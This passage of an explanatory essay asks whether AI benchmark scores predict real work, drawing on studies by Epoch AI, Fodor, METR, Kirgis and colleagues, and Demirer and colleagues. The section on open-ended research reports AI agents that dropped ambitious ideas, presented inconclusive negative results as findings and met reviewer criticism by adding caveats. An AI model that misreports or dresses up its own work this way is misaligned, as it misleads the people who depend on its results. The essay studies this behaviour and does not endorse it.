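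A proper test would need to compare models of about the same age. With 20 such models and a measured correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.87, which excludes zero but leaves the strength of the relationship uncertain. The benchmark must also be easy enough to separate the models. The near-zero launch scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, are almost useless for ranking models.

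Outsiders don't know the training data, so they also can't be sure that a new benchmark differs enough from it. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make models look narrower than they are.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still lists the reason for the correlations as an open question. Epoch gives two observations that favour the deep world. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which Epoch thinks developers are unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that asks for large software packages written from scratch, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. The simplest lookup-table theory does not easily explain this result, though a task may require mostly the same reasoning in either language. Epoch is less sure how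 far models generalise to tasks further from their training, including those that are hard to check.

### Coached tests predict less

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts performance on something else that matters, such as work. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmarks have lost much of their predictive validity. He draws on research into intelligence tests, including a 2001 study of practice and coaching by te Nijenhuis and colleagues. He writes that people who practise parts of an IQ test score higher, but the test then predicts their performance on other tasks less well. He expects the problem to be worse for language models, because developers can adapt a model to a test much more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a person.

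A simple example shows when coaching does this. Suppose that

score = ability + coaching

and that the quality of a model's work has a correlation of 0.8 with its ability and none with its coaching. If every model gets the same 15 points of coaching, the scores rise but still have a correlation of 0.8 with work. If coaching varies between models as much as ability does, and independently of it, the correlation falls to

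0.8 × 1/√2 ≈ 0.57

Coaching therefore makes scores misleading about how good models are, but it distorts their ranking only when it is unequal. Fodor's argument is strongest for comparisons between developers who prepare for different tests, and it is consistent with the large changes in ranking that researchers found after equal preparation.

Fodor also says that few benchmarks have evidence that high scores go with success on real tasks. He cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals, most of whom doubted that benchmarks were relevant to their work. This shows that the evidence was lacking in early 2025, but scores could still have had predictive value. His conclusion that benchmark results are "highly unsuitable" for measuring general competence needs support from studies that compare scores with performance in actual work.

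### Code that passes tests but fails review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of bug fixes in which OpenAI's audit found leaked solutions and faulty tests. METR asked four maintainers of the original software projects to review 296 fixes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The fixes covered 95 problems from three projects. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each fix, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

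Reviewers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24.2 points below the benchmark score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept.

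Some rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or did not follow the project's standards, which the benchmark's tests do not check. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise the code after getting comments. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the faults, and it does not claim that the models lacked the ability to pass review.

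The gap may also be slightly too large because METR counted every fix that failed the tests as unacceptable, and OpenAI found that some tests reject correct solutions. To check this, METR had the maintainers review 31 failed fixes. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of 27 problems, and correcting for this made little difference.

The same study gives the most direct evidence here that higher benchmark scores can go with better work, although smaller rises in the score were a poor guide. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of fixes that passed the tests and went to the maintainers rose from 30 to 51, and acceptance also rose considerably. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing fixes, but acceptance hardly improved, because it produced working fixes of poor quality for many problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had only three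 more passing fixes than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality.

METR also estimated that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the standard error was 5.5 points and the difference was smaller and not statistically significant among models that were state of the art when released. All the models date from late 2025 or earlier.

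### Research without an answer key

Passing a code review still depends on solving a well-defined problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that also requires choosing a good approach. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, extra money for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

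Both agents did the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their research was much worse and received grades of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive experiments, then presented the negative results as findings. Both left more than half of their budgets for model calls unspent.

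The agents could also ask for automated reviews. One reviewing tool was lenient, but the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

If models are fitted to their tests, we would expect this combination of good engineering and poor judgement, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. The result also surprised collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a survey beforehand had predicted errors that the agents could not fix.

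Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, so the failures were not limited to one model. The study shows that high-scoring models can fail at research, but it did not compare models with a wide range of benchmark scores, so it does not show whether higher scores make success more likely.

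### From writing code to releasing software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied working programmers on a much larger scale, following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They recorded when each developer began using AI tools and compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using an earlier comparison group made it less likely that those developers were also using AI.

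The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools: programs that suggest the next piece of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Proposed changes for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
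| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers also examined four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. This could mean that many of them are poor or that good ones take time to gain users, and the data don't show which.

Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the shrinking effect to the people who still have to review and release the code. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

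output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI-assisted work and H is the human work that follows. If both start at 1 and A rises to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise it by no more than 26%. An excellent model and a mediocre one could therefore have almost the same effect on releases.

Each generation of tools added to the gains. Suggestion tools alone raised commits by about 40%, and the full set raised them by 180%. The increases also followed the launches of major new models. This is good evidence that progress in AI has brought some practical gains, but the study did not use benchmark scores. The tools also became more independent as the models improved, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the models themselves. AI developers train their models heavily on programming, so the result may not carry over to other work.

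Epoch AI found a similar trend in 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's accepted changes would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated those times, so the figures depend on how accurate the estimates are. The trend could also come from people using the tools more, even if the models had not improved.

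### Other reasons for the gap

A gap between test scores and useful work, like the one that puzzled Sutskever, can have causes other than poor generalisation. A model may lack information that an experienced employee has, such as why a company rejected an earlier design. Real jobs also tend to be longer than test questions, so a model has more chances to make a mistake. Customers may care about qualities that the test does not measure, such as the readability of code. Firms can also be slow to use even a very capable model, and Epoch AI reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

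The three studies differ in which of these explanations they can exclude:

| Explanation | METR | Kirgis and colleagues | Demirer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | No, because the models received no comments from maintainers | Partly, because the agents could search the web but lacked the authors' months of experience | No |
| Long tasks | Yes, because the tests and maintainers judged the same short fixes | No | No |
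| Standards that tests omit | No, and these explain part of the gap | Partly, because the agents had the conference's review form | No |
| Slow adoption | Yes | Yes | Only among the developers studied, not among their employers or customers |

None of them isolates weak generalisation, because none compares work that resembles a model's training with work that doesn't. An evaluator could make that comparison with two sets of paid jobs, one similar to popular benchmarks and one unlike them. Jobs in both sets would take people equally long, come with equally complete instructions and be judged by the same standards. If a model did much worse on the unfamiliar jobs and experienced workers did not, missing context, task length, hidden standards and slow adoption would be poor explanations for the gap.
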